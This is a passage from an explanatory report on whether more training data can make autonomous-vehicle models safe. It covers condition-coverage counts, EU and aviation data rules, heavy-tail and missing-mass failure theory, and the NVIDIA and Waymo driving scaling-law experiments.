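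Some problems still don't show up in the count. Kaakai and colleagues consider inliers hard to detect or correct because they look like nominal points. Novelty data usually appear because the engineers described the domain with too few parameters, and filling every cell doesn't reveal that a parameter is missing.

### Covering combinations

A camera on a road needs a much longer list than a take-off model. It might include weather, light, road surface, type of road, traffic, the pedestrian's clothing and posture, and what partly hides the pedestrian from view. Suppose there are 20 such conditions, each with four possible values. The number of combinations of *k* conditions is

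C(20, k) × 4^k

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* conditions out of 20.

| What the data must contain at least once | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| Every single value | 80 |
| Every pair of values | 3,040 |
| Every triple | 72,960 |
| Every group of four | 1,240,320 |
| Every full combination of all 20 conditions | about 1.1 × 10¹² |

Recording every full combination, at one per second, would take about 35,000 years. Pairs are much easier to cover because each scene contains 190 of them. A few dozen carefully chosen scenes can include all 3,040 pairs, and a few hundred can include all the triples.

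*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses a measure of this kind called k-projection coverage. Each image has labels for conditions such as weather and lighting, and software checks which combinations of labels appear in the data. It can also suggest the images that would add the most missing combinations. Some of these suggestions are odd, such as a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow, so engineers must consider how likely each scene is and how hard it would be to photograph.

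The researchers applied their method to a stop sign recogniser and to a model that finds railway tracks in images. For the railway model, they started with 8,500 images taken from trains and trams and considered 20 labels, such as "human", "fence" and "traffic_light". If each label is either present or absent, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations of all 20 labels, and 8,500 images can include at most 0.8% of them. Each pair of labels has only four possible combinations, which makes 760 across all the pairs.

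Sahu and Carlan regard a new test image as valuable if it exposes a weakness. In both cases the models scored worse after the researchers added images, as intended. The lower score is not an estimate of the failure rate in operation, because the researchers chose the images for their difficulty. To estimate that rate from the score, they would need importance weights, which depend on how often each combination occurs in operation.

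Covering a pair once also gives little evidence of how well a model handles it. A model that gets one image of a pedestrian in fog right could still fail on half of such images. A useful requirement would therefore state how many examples each combination needs, based on the failure rate allowed for that combination.

### Are pairs or triples enough?

Software testers check pairs of settings because many bugs in ordinary programs depend on only one or two of them. Koopman's example of a hand-held stop sign suggests that checking pairs is not enough for driving. A person, a pole and a stop sign are all common in training data. If the person is resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign from "stop" to "slow".

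Scenes of a person leaning on a fixed stop sign and of a construction worker holding one contain the same triple of person, pole and stop sign. A data set could contain a thousand scenes of the first kind and none of the second, and a coverage tool would still count the triple as covered, because the triple doesn't include whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

An engineer who thought of this could add "fixed or hand-held" to the list. The network must still learn to tell the two apart in an image. Koopman mentions several clues, including high-visibility clothing, a visible construction zone, where the sign stands and whether the pole touches the road surface. Each clue can mislead. The construction zone may be around a corner, for example, and a worker in a bright vest may lean on a fixed sign. If there are 20 conditions with four possible values each, and the right decision depends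 on five of them together, there are about 16 million combinations to cover. If it depends on six, there are about 159 million.

School traffic adds more cases. A crossing guard's stop sign means "stay stopped" when the guard holds it out, but drivers should disregard it when it hangs at the guard's side. The sign on a school bus counts only when it is extended. A pupil may wear a T-shirt with a large stop sign on it, and the car must treat the pupil as a pedestrian. Some relevant conditions would be hard to put on any general list. In one of Koopman's examples, students run across a busy road from their buses because university classes start in a few minutes.

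Covering pairs and triples of conditions is therefore a useful minimum. A missing pair is a definite gap that a developer can find with little effort. But a complete set of pairs doesn't show that the data are adequate, because a dangerous combination may involve more conditions, or a condition that nobody listed.

The example also explains why Koopman defines an edge case differently from Kaakai and colleagues. They use the term for a case at the limit of an allowed range, even if the developer has thousands of examples of it, whereas he uses it for anything under-represented in the training data, however common in the world. If the training data contain only dry roads and very wet ones, a damp road after rain might be an edge case in his sense. It is far from the limit of the range, but the model may arbitrarily treat it as completely dry or completely wet.

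Koopman's definition is better suited to learned models, since a model need not do badly at the limit of a range if its training included plenty of examples there. But the definition doesn't specify how many examples are enough. Koopman says that, unless the equipment is defective, any mistake by a self-driving car means by definition that it has met an edge case. On that reading, a developer may learn that a situation was under-represented only after the car has failed. Defining edge cases this way also means attributing every such mistake to the training data and assuming that better data would have prevented it.

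### What laws and standards require

A rule could make representativeness partly measurable. It could require at least 100 examples of every combination of three listed conditions, though this test would miss any condition left off the list. It could also require the share of rainy driving in the data to be within one percentage point of the share in operation. A random sample of 10,000 independent scenes would normally meet that requirement, but matching shares this way works only for common conditions. The main laws and standards name the desired properties and leave most of the numbers to the developer.

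The EU's AI Act is the broadest example. Its *Article 10* requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have "the appropriate statistical properties" and take account of the setting in which people will use the system. "Complete" suggests coverage and "statistical properties" suggests a match with operating conditions, but Article 10 gives no metric or threshold for either. Developers must also identify gaps in their data and work out how to address them.

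These requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Even then, Article 10 will not apply directly to cars, trains or aircraft. They belong to Section B of Annex I, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few other articles of the Act cover that group. The EU expects each industry's own laws to adopt corresponding requirements in due course. Under the amended law, new aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements into account.

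More precise tests could come from the technical standards that support the Act. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

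According to NASA slides, the first guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covered the completeness and representativeness of data. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. Under EASA's approach, developers define an operating domain for the learned component and use it to select, collect and prepare the data. However, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) notes that EASA specifies certain properties of the domain but not what format or method to use.

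In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the different areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Kaakai and colleagues intended their categories for a separate industry document, SAE ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe), which committees of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still writing in 2023. The categories would give engineers a common way to describe gaps, but not a way to determine how much data would fill them.

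ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading a scene. Sahu and Carlan report that the standard requires data sets to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, developers write requirements for their data sets and check the data against them. Developers following AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, also write and justify requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Both documents make the developer's reasoning easier to review, but the reviewer still has to judge whether that reasoning is good enough.

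There may be no agreed number to put in such documents. Sahu and Carlan write that there is no generally accepted definition of adequate test data for learned components, and the National Academies committee lists the lack of better tools for specifying data requirements as a research gap. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, through which European space agencies and companies set standards, excludes software in the most critical category and leaves each project to define its own standards. It does suggest that an F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, should be above 0.9 as a rule of thumb for very good performance, but a pedestrian detector could score 0.9 while missing one person in ten.

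## How fast should failures fall as data grows, in theory?

Laws and standards mostly leave developers to decide how much data is enough. A very simple model shows that the amount needed depends largely on how many rare hazards there are and how rare each is.

Suppose that a car meets hazard type *i* with probability p_i in each mile. It fails whenever it meets a type that its training data lack, and it never fails on a type that the data contain. After *n* miles of data collection, the chance that type *i* is still missing is (1 − p_i)^n. The expected failure rate per mile is therefore

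R(n) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

R(n) is the expected value of what statisticians call the missing mass, the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in a sample. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) uses the same sum to describe a program that memorises every labelled example and fails on anything new.

After 100 million miles, a hazard that occurs once in a million miles has almost certainly appeared in the data, so it no longer causes failures. A hazard that occurs once in 10 billion miles is probably still missing from the data, but the car hardly ever meets it. The hazards most likely to cause a failure at this stage are those that occur about once in 100 million miles. Each still has a 37% chance of being missing, and the car meets it a hundred times as often as the rarer one. As the fleet drives further, the hazards most likely to cause failures are increasingly rare ones.

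### Estimating what is still missing

A fleet's records can provide an estimate of the missing mass even though nobody knows the individual probabilities. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by *n*. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces this work to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. If a fleet has recorded 40 hazard types exactly once each in 10 million miles, the estimated rate of meeting a new type is about once every 250,000 miles.

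The method works because the expected number of types seen exactly once is

Σ n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

Dividing by *n* gives R(n − 1), the expected missing mass one mile earlier. After millions of miles, one mile makes no practical difference.

The estimate is less useful for proving that a very small failure rate has been reached. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's mean squared error can be as high as about 0.6/n, or a typical error of 0.78/√n. After 10 billion miles, that error would be about 8 failures per million miles, while a target of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour at 30 mph is only 0.03 per million miles. The error is usually much smaller than this worst case when new hazards are rare. For example, if 40 hazard types had been seen once, the estimate would be uncertain by roughly a fifth.

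Engineers also have to decide which events belong to the same type. If they treat every dangerous scene as unique, every type is new and the estimate stays high however much data they collect. If they put all pedestrians into one type, the estimate soon drops to zero, even if the car has never encountered a person lying in the road.

### Equally likely hazards and the heavy tail ceiling

In the simplest case, there are *N* hazard types, each with the same probability *p*. The failure rate then falls exponentially:

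R(n) ≈ N p e^(−np)

This sounds fast, but it takes about 1/p miles for the rate to fall to 37% of its starting value. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gives two examples in which a car starts with one dangerous surprise per million miles. In the first, there are 100 types of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. In the second, there are 100,000 types, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Koopman calculated what would happen after a billion miles of testing, and the same formula gives the other rows:

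| Miles driven | Miles per failure with 100 types | Miles per failure with 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 22 billion | 1.01 million |
| 10 billion | Practically no failures | 1.1 million |
| 100 billion | Practically no failures | 2.7 million |
| 1 trillion | Practically no failures | 22 billion |

Both cars begin with the same failure rate, so a developer can't tell from that rate alone which one they have. With 100 types, a billion miles contains about ten examples of each, but with 100,000 types it contains examples of only 1% of them, and fixing those barely lowers the failure rate.

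Koopman calls this the heavy tail ceiling. His post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving, failing and fixing each failure. In this example, safety would plateau for a very long time but not forever, since a trillion miles would deal with the longer list too. The 10 billion miles that Musk called for would include only about a tenth of the types on that list.

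### A limit for any finite list

Real hazards are not equally likely. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a limit that holds whatever their frequencies are. They were studying faults in ordinary software, where a fault causes failures at some rate until engineers notice and correct it. In terms of the driving model, type *i* still contributes p_i e^(−n p_i) to the failure rate after *n* miles. This contribution is largest when p_i = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. No type can contribute more than that, so for *N* types

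R(n) ≤ N / (en)

A developer could therefore guarantee a low failure rate without knowing how common each type of hazard is, provided there are few enough types. With 10 billion miles of data collected at 30 mph, the developer could guarantee at most 10⁻⁴ failures per hour if there were no more than about 90,000 types. For 10⁻⁶ per hour, there could be only about 900 types, and for 10⁻⁸, only nine.

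The actual failure rate may be much lower than the limit, which it reaches only if every hazard occurs about once in *n* miles. Bishop and Bloomfield calculated that if software faults are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude in failure rate, the limit is about four times too high. They also compared it with records from real software. In an experiment with three programs containing 31 distinct faults, most intervals between failures were longer than the limit required. The only interval that fell far short came from a fault that a correction had introduced.

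For ordinary software, engineers can estimate *N* from the length of the program. They have no similar way to count the hazards on a road, and Koopman thinks that for practical purposes there are infinitely many. If *N* is infinite, the formula gives no guarantee. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that if a program had infinitely many faults, each infinitely unlikely to appear, no amount of testing and correction would improve it.

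### Tails that follow a power law

A system can still become reliable when the list of possible hazards is endless, if the hazards become rare quickly enough. One common pattern is a power law, in which the *i*-th most common hazard has probability proportional to i^(−a). If *a* is 2, the tenth most common hazard is a hundred times rarer than the first.

After *n* miles, a fleet has met most hazards with a probability above 1/n. For a power law, there are about n^(1/a) of these, ignoring constant factors. The remaining types have a total probability proportional to

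(n^(1/a))^(1−a) = n^(−(1−1/a))

This is the result that Hutter derives for memorised examples. The heavier the tail, the closer *a* is to 1 and the more slowly the failure rate falls:

| Frequency of the *i*-th hazard | Failure rate falls as | Data needed for a 10-fold reduction | Data needed for a 1,000-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a constant factor each time | 1/n | 10 times | 1,000 times |
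| i^(−3) | n^(−0.67) | 32 times | 32,000 times |
| i^(−2) | n^(−0.5) | 100 times | 1 million times |
| i^(−1.5) | n^(−0.33) | 1,000 times | 1 billion times |
| i^(−1.1) | n^(−0.09) | 10¹¹ times | 10³³ times |

If a fleet had already driven 10 billion miles and *a* were 2, a further thousandfold reduction in failures would take 10¹⁶ miles, or about 3,000 years of all the driving in the United States. If the tail were much lighter, with each hazard half as common as the one before, the same reduction would take 10 trillion miles, or about three years of that driving.

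With real hazards, the failure rate may also fall at different speeds as data grows. Hutter shows that when some types of hazard are far more common than others, the failure rate can fall quickly at first and then much more slowly, once rarer types cause most of the remaining failures. Fast early progress is therefore weak evidence of how quickly failures from rare hazards will fall. If the number of types is finite, the failure rate can instead start to fall faster near the end. When Hutter applied his model to the words of a book, the error followed a power law for a while but eventually fell faster, because the book contained a limited number of different words.

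### Scaling laws

Researchers often find similar curves when they train real networks on increasing amounts of data. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to such results, for how error falls as data, model size or computing power grows. A common version for data is

E(n) = E_∞ + k n^(−β)

where β is the scaling exponent and E_∞ is the error floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data. An exponent of 0.5 means that 100 times the data cuts the error above the floor by a factor of ten. Hutter gives noisy labels as one cause of a floor. If annotators sometimes disagree about whether a shape is a pedestrian, even a perfect model will sometimes disagree with them. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, fit such formulas to driving models.

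The missing-mass model explains these curves by the number of types still unseen. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) offer a different explanation for cases where the amount of data limits the model. They suggest that the examples lie on a smooth surface and that the network effectively fills in the gaps between them. More data shrinks these gaps, at a rate that depends on the surface's dimension *d*, roughly the number of independent ways the examples can vary. If error is proportional to the distance between neighbouring examples, it falls as n^(−1/d). Halving the error then takes 4 times as much data in two dimensions and 1,024 times as much in ten.

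In the first explanation, the car has never seen anything like a fallen motorcyclist. In the second, it has seen fallen motorcyclists, but not from this angle or in this light. Both lead to a power law, so the shape of the curve doesn't show which explanation is right. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three theories of such scaling and describes its causes as poorly understood. Most scaling laws also describe an average, which can hide a rare hazard, as the training loss can.

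### What learning theory can guarantee

Classical learning theory tries to guarantee a model's error without any assumptions about the tail. The textbook argument starts with the number *H* of different functions that a model could represent. Suppose that training finds one that makes no mistakes on *n* randomly drawn examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error rate is below ε if

n ≥ (1/ε) × (ln H + ln(1/δ))

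The data needed therefore grows as 1/error. If no available function fits all the examples, a developer can still guarantee that the true error rate is within ε of the training error rate, but this takes

n ≥ (1/(2ε²)) × (ln H + ln(2/δ))

so the data needed grows as 1/error². A thousandfold reduction takes a thousand times the data in the first case and a million times in the second.

The problem for a large network is the size of ln H. A network with a billion 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(32 billion) functions, which makes ln H about 22 billion. Guaranteeing an error rate below 1% would take 2.2 trillion examples, and guaranteeing one below 10⁻⁸ would take 2.2 × 10¹⁸. If the network classified a million training images perfectly, the formula would guarantee only that its error rate was below 22,000, which is uninformative because an error rate can't be above 1.

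Networks often work well with far less data than this. The formula gives such a high figure because it covers every function the network could represent, including ones that training would never produce.

Classical theory can also predict faster improvement than large networks show. Hutter notes that when a model has a fixed number of parameters and more examples than parameters, its error normally falls as 1/√n or 1/n, where n is the number of examples. The exponents that researchers had measured for large networks were below 0.5, which means their error fell more slowly than either rate. He suspects that any explanation of this slower improvement must involve data of unlimited complexity, such as an endless list of types.

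### Learning from a hazard after recording it

So far, we have assumed that the car learns each hazard as soon as it appears in the data. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that a network may fail to learn from rare events even when the data contain them. They consider this problem more fundamental than whether the tail is heavy.

Each batch of training examples pushes the network's parameters in a slightly different direction, called the gradient. Suppose only a fraction ρ of the examples carries useful information about safety, and the rest push the parameters in random directions that cancel out on average. Liu and Feng show that the variance of the gradient is then at least 1/ρ times what it would be if training used only the useful examples. If one example in a million is useful, the variance is at least a million times as high, and averaging away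 the extra noise takes at least a million times as many examples.

Methods for learning from unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, according to Liu and Feng, while the ratio in safety-critical driving often exceeds a million to 1. The imbalance grows as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

The millionfold figure depends on two assumptions that may not be true at the same time. Liu and Feng assume that the network learns nothing on average from ordinary examples, which makes sense for a pedestrian detector only after it has learned to recognise ordinary pedestrians. They also assume that ordinary and dangerous examples push the parameters equally hard, which they expect mainly at the start of training. Once the network handles ordinary pedestrians well, those images should produce smaller pushes and less noise. The argument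 is still a good reason not to train on everything a fleet records, though it applies less to developers who select the dangerous moments.

### Must a car see every type of hazard?

Optimists reply that a model doesn't need to see every hazard, because it can generalise. A network that has learned about people and umbrellas separately may recognise a person behind an umbrella without having seen the two together. Human drivers can also cope with a situation they don't recognise by slowing down until they understand it. Koopman once did this when he saw a person beside the road and a dog in the middle of it, and something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash that he couldn't see.

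In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) studied how much this kind of generalisation could help. They generated artificial data with a grammar whose rules expand a label into symbols, and those symbols into further symbols. Complete inputs rarely repeat, so a network can't do well by memorising them and has to work out the rules. At one level of the grammar, they made some rules much more common than others, with frequencies that follow a power law.

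The networks learned to classify new combinations, but learning the common rules did not help them deduce the rare ones. After a long initial phase, their error fell as n^(−(1−1/a)), the same rate as for Hutter's memorising program, except that *a* now describes how quickly the rules become rare. In one experiment, the predicted number of examples needed to learn a rule was 625 divided by the rule's frequency, or about 625,000 for a rule that applied one time in a thousand.

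For a car, this suggests treating each hazard type as a rule instead of a complete scene. The 20 road conditions listed earlier have about a trillion full combinations but only 80 single values, so a model that learned each value separately and could combine them correctly would have much less to learn. But a rule such as "a worker may turn this stop sign around" would still need its own examples, and if the frequencies of such rules have a heavy tail, progress would still be slow.

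The result depends on the task. When the researchers trained networks to predict the next symbol instead of classifying the whole input, the exponent depended on the grammar's layers and not on how rare its rules were, though rare rules still took more data to learn. The grammar is also much simpler than a street, and a real model may learn a rule from data collected outside the fleet. Liu and Feng suggest using models trained on large collections of text and images, which might include photographs of roadworks that no car in the fleet has passed. They also point out that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours.

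The missing-mass model can include generalisation by assuming that the car handles some new types correctly. If it always handles 90% of them, the failure rate is ten times lower at every stage, but a further thousandfold reduction still takes the same multiple of data. Generalisation makes failures fall faster as data grows only if it improves with experience. For example, if *a* is 2 and the share of new types the car mishandles falls as n^(−0.2), the failure rate falls as n^(−0.7), and a thousandfold reduction takes about 19,000 times the data instead of a million times. The optimists' case therefore depends on cars getting better at handling the unfamiliar, as well as on how much they have seen.

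### If one example is not enough, or the fix fails

A network will rarely learn a hazard from a single example. Bishop and Bloomfield considered a similar case, in which engineers can correct a fault only after it has caused *d* failures. Their limit then becomes Nd/(en), so if a network needs 100 encounters to learn each hazard, the same guarantee requires 100 times as many miles. For a power-law tail, needing more encounters doesn't change the exponent.

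Failures would fall more slowly if rarer hazards need more examples, as they might when examples of ordinary driving vastly outnumber them. If the number of examples needed were proportional to a hazard's rarity, the exponent would be halved. With *a* = 2, a thousandfold reduction in failures would take a trillion times the data instead of a million.

Retraining may also fail to fix the problem. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the difficulty comes from training one network to do the whole driving task, since it can be hard to work out which data will correct a particular behavior. If 1% of a car's original failures came from hazards it could not be trained to handle, retraining could cut its failure rate by at most a factor of 100.

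A correction can introduce new faults too. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that this matters little in the long run, because further use will expose the new faults as well. But they assume that correcting one fault leaves the others unchanged. Retraining a neural network can change all of its parameters, so the network may lose its ability to handle a hazard it previously handled correctly. Developers would have to retest the old hazards after every update.

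The model also assumes that the car keeps driving in the same conditions. Bishop and Bloomfield found that a telephone switch's software became less reliable after long use, apparently because new installations used it differently. A driverless car could likewise become less reliable when it moves to a new city. If the world keeps producing new hazards, the failure rate may stop falling.

### How heavy is the tail?

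In his 2018 slides, Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", and his two lists of surprises are illustrations, not measurements. Better measurements exist for ordinary software. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) present evidence that the failure rates of software faults are close to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve. They suggest this is because a program reaches a faulty piece of code only after a series of branches, so the probability of reaching it is the product of the probabilities of taking each branch.

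For seven IBM and Stratus software products, the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, was between 2.56 and 3.51. With σ = 3, the middle two-thirds of faults cover a 400-fold range of failure rates. The failure rate after time *t* is then at most

N / (σ√(2π) t)

which is nearly three times lower than the general limit. Such a tail is wide, but it eventually becomes thinner than a power law. Once half of the original failure rate has gone, a further thousandfold reduction takes some tens of thousands of times as much use, compared with a million times for a power law with *a* = 2. A dangerous scene on the road may also require several independent conditions to coincide, so its probability could be a similar product, but results from operating systems don't establish that.

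Machine learning researchers have begun to apply the same statistics to models in use. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing approach, which covers situations that have never appeared, to include those with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. This is closer to what a developer needs, since a network rarely learns from one example.

A driving fleet could estimate *a* from its own records. If the tail follows a power law, the number of different hazard types the fleet has met should grow as n^(1/a). With *a* = 2, ten times the miles would reveal about three times as many types, and about half of the types recorded so far would have appeared only once. With *a* = 1.5, ten times the miles would reveal nearly five times as many, and two-thirds would have appeared only once. The engineers would have to define the types in advance and keep the definitions fixed, because a change in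 labelling could otherwise look like a change in the tail.

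## How fast have errors fallen in experiments?

Researchers measure how quickly errors fall by training the same kind of model on larger and larger data sets and giving every version the same test. The main experiments on driving increase data or computing power by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Most track average error, which can hide rare failures.

### From 16 to 8,192 hours of driving

Naumann and colleagues, working with the chip maker NVIDIA, built ten training sets from recordings of more than 400,000 km of driving in over ten countries. The sets doubled in size from 16 hours to 8,192 hours, and all had nearly the same mix of roads, light and weather. The test recordings came from places not in the training data, so a model couldn't score well by memorizing a particular junction.

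The model used one image from a front camera, the car's current motion and any instruction to turn or change lanes to predict the car's path over the next three seconds. It was trained by imitation learning, which means learning to copy recorded behaviour, in this case the path the car had taken. The researchers used an open-loop test, which compares a model's outputs with a recording without letting the outputs change what happens next. They measured how far the predicted positions were from the real ones, and the miss rate, which is the share of predictions that ended more than 2 metres from the car's real position.

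They tried four formulas for the error E after *n* hours of data. The other symbols are constants to be fitted:

| Formula | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| E = k n^(−β) | A plain power law |
| E = E_∞ + k n^(−β) | An error floor, E_∞ |
| E = k (1/n + γ)^β | Different behaviour with small and large data sets |
| E − E_∞ = k n^(−β) (E_0 − E)^α | A floor, and the error E_0 of an untrained model |

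To choose between them, the researchers fitted each formula to the results for 16 to 512 hours and checked its predictions for 1,024 and 2,048 hours. The plain power law did badly because the real curve bent. The power law with a floor did about as well as the most complicated formula, so the researchers preferred it for everything except turns, where the third formula predicted better.

The table below shows the results of the fits to all ten data sets. Each measure is scaled so that its worst value is 1, and the last two columns are calculated from the fitted formulas.

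| Measure | Exponent | Floor | Error at 8,192 hours | Share that unlimited data would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the real path | 0.417 | 0.520 | 0.554 | 6% |
| Distance after three seconds | 0.396 | 0.543 | 0.581 | 7% |
| Miss rate | 0.399 | 0.352 | 0.405 | 13% |

If the error had no floor, an exponent of 0.4 would mean that cutting it tenfold takes about 320 times as much data. But under the fitted floor, adding data would remove at most about 13% of this model's remaining misses, however much was added.

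The floor is also why the data needed for further progress is forecast to rise so steeply. Naumann and colleagues estimate that reducing the distance error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, while 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000, or about 31 years of continuous recording. Even these figures may be too low. When the researchers used the formula to extrapolate from results up to 2,048 hours, it predicted 4,793 hours for an accuracy that actually took 8,192.

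The floor depends partly on the size of the network. A larger network, with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million, matched the smaller network's best result with only about 3,000 hours of data. The fitted floor also depends on which results go into the fit. A developer with only 256 hours of data could have used only the five smallest data sets. The best fit to those had no floor and implied an error of about 0.69 metres at 8,192 hours, where the real error was 0.91 metres.

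Less common manoeuvres improved more slowly or remained harder to predict. Lane changes made up 3% of the data, and their error fell with an exponent of 0.35, compared with 0.41 for lane keeping. With 8,192 hours of training data, the average error in predicted position was 1.54 metres for lane changes and 0.88 metres for lane keeping. Lane changes are still ordinary driving, and Naumann and colleagues left unusual and dangerous situations out of their analysis because finding them would have required separate definitions and labels.

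### What happens when the model drives

In a closed-loop test, the model acts, and its errors affect what it encounters next. Naumann and colleagues tested their models in a photorealistic simulator, in two motorway scenarios with very little traffic, and measured how far the car drove before leaving the road. The distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km, although the open-loop scores kept improving.

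The researchers attribute the plateau partly to a weakness of learning by imitation. A small steering error moves the car slightly off centre, where the recordings contain few examples of what to do. Another error is then more likely, and the car drifts further from the situations in the recordings. More recordings of careful drivers add few examples of recovering from such positions. The researchers also altered the training images to look more like the simulator's and enlarged the part of the network that plans the path, but neither change ended the plateau.

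Waymo obtained a more encouraging result in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). Using 447,000 hours of driving by its human safety drivers, the company trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, at seven computing budgets. The models predicted how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The best training loss at each budget fell as a power law in computing power, but the curve bent here too, and a power law that levels off at a constant fitted it much better.

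The researchers then briefly trained the models further to follow a planned route and had them drive in simulation. The number of failed scenarios also fell towards a constant as computing power increased, roughly following a power law. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of computing power, just over two orders of magnitude, is too narrow to establish a power law for these driving measures.

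The NVIDIA and Waymo results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | NVIDIA | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Camera images, without any history | Road layout, traffic lights and five seconds of road users' movements |
| What grew | Data, for a given network | Computing power, with data and model size growing together |
| Simulation | Two motorway scenarios with little traffic | 30-second scenarios chosen for interest and variety, with other road users |
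| What counts as a failure | Leaving the road | A collision, or much more or less progress than a human driver |
| Result | No improvement after 256 hours | Failures kept falling, towards a constant |

The difference in inputs may matter most. NVIDIA's model learned from real images but then had to interpret computer-generated ones, so the simulator's appearance could have limited its performance. Waymo's model received the positions of other road users as data and didn't have to find them in an image. Its result is therefore evidence about planning, and gives little reason to think a camera system would stop missing pedestrians. Waymo's model also generated 128 possible paths at every step and chose one close to the others, which should filter out some isolated mistakes.

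The Waymo experiment doesn't isolate the effect of data either. Baniodeh and colleagues found that the best model size grows in proportion to compute^0.63, and the best number of training examples in proportion to compute^0.44. With 100 times the compute, a developer would therefore use a model about 18 times larger and only about 8 times as many examples. Some of the fall in failures must come from the larger models.

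Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a gap between open-loop and closed-loop results because they compared models with different designs. That can't explain the plateau that Naumann and colleagues found at NVIDIA, where the design stayed the same as the data grew. Naumann and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zheng and colleagues as a second example of an early closed-loop plateau, but Baniodeh and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing a power law in both open-loop and closed-loop tests.

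The constant left over at Waymo might shrink with better data. The researchers suspect it comes mainly from the limited size of the data set, the overlap between training examples and the simple description of each scene. They also got more training data from each mile by using the car's recordings of the vehicles around it. Ten miles of these recordings improved the model about as much as two to three miles of human demonstration. All those vehicles were near a Waymo car, so recordings from elsewhere might be less useful.

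### Learning by imitation and by practice

If recordings contain too few examples of recovering from mistakes, a model could practise in a simulator instead. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives rewards for good outcomes and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more of them. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, compared this approach with imitation on nine-second scenes from a public Waymo data set. They left out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses, which their simulator couldn't handle. The results on new scenes were:

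| Training scenes | Imitation: collided | Imitation: left the road | Practice: collided | Practice: left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.3% | 35.2% | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 11.4% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| 80,000 | 7.3% | 6.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

Imitation stopped improving after about 10,000 to 20,000 scenes. If each vehicle's path is counted separately, 10,000 scenes contain roughly 120 hours of driving, so this experiment and NVIDIA's plateaued after similar amounts of data. Both used small networks, which may partly explain the plateaus.

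With the same 10,000 scenes, practice in simulation led to a collision rate less than a third of that from imitation, which supports the idea that imitation was limiting performance. But the amount of practice grew along with the number of scenes, from 100 million simulated steps to a billion, or about 28,000 hours of driving at a tenth of a second per step. The recorded scenes provided the starting points and the simulator supplied most of the experience, so the collision curve is a poor measure of what recorded data alone can do.

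Jeon and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict where other vehicles would be a few seconds later from a network's internal activity. More data helped the networks disregard distant vehicles, but not pick out the nearby ones that were about to come closer. Before a collision, the signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last second, whether the model had learned by imitation or by practice. By then it was usually too late to avoid the crash. Both kinds of model drove worse when the researchers removed all the other vehicles, although an empty road should be easier. The models had apparently learned to use traffic as a cue for where to drive.

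### Average error in dangerous scenes

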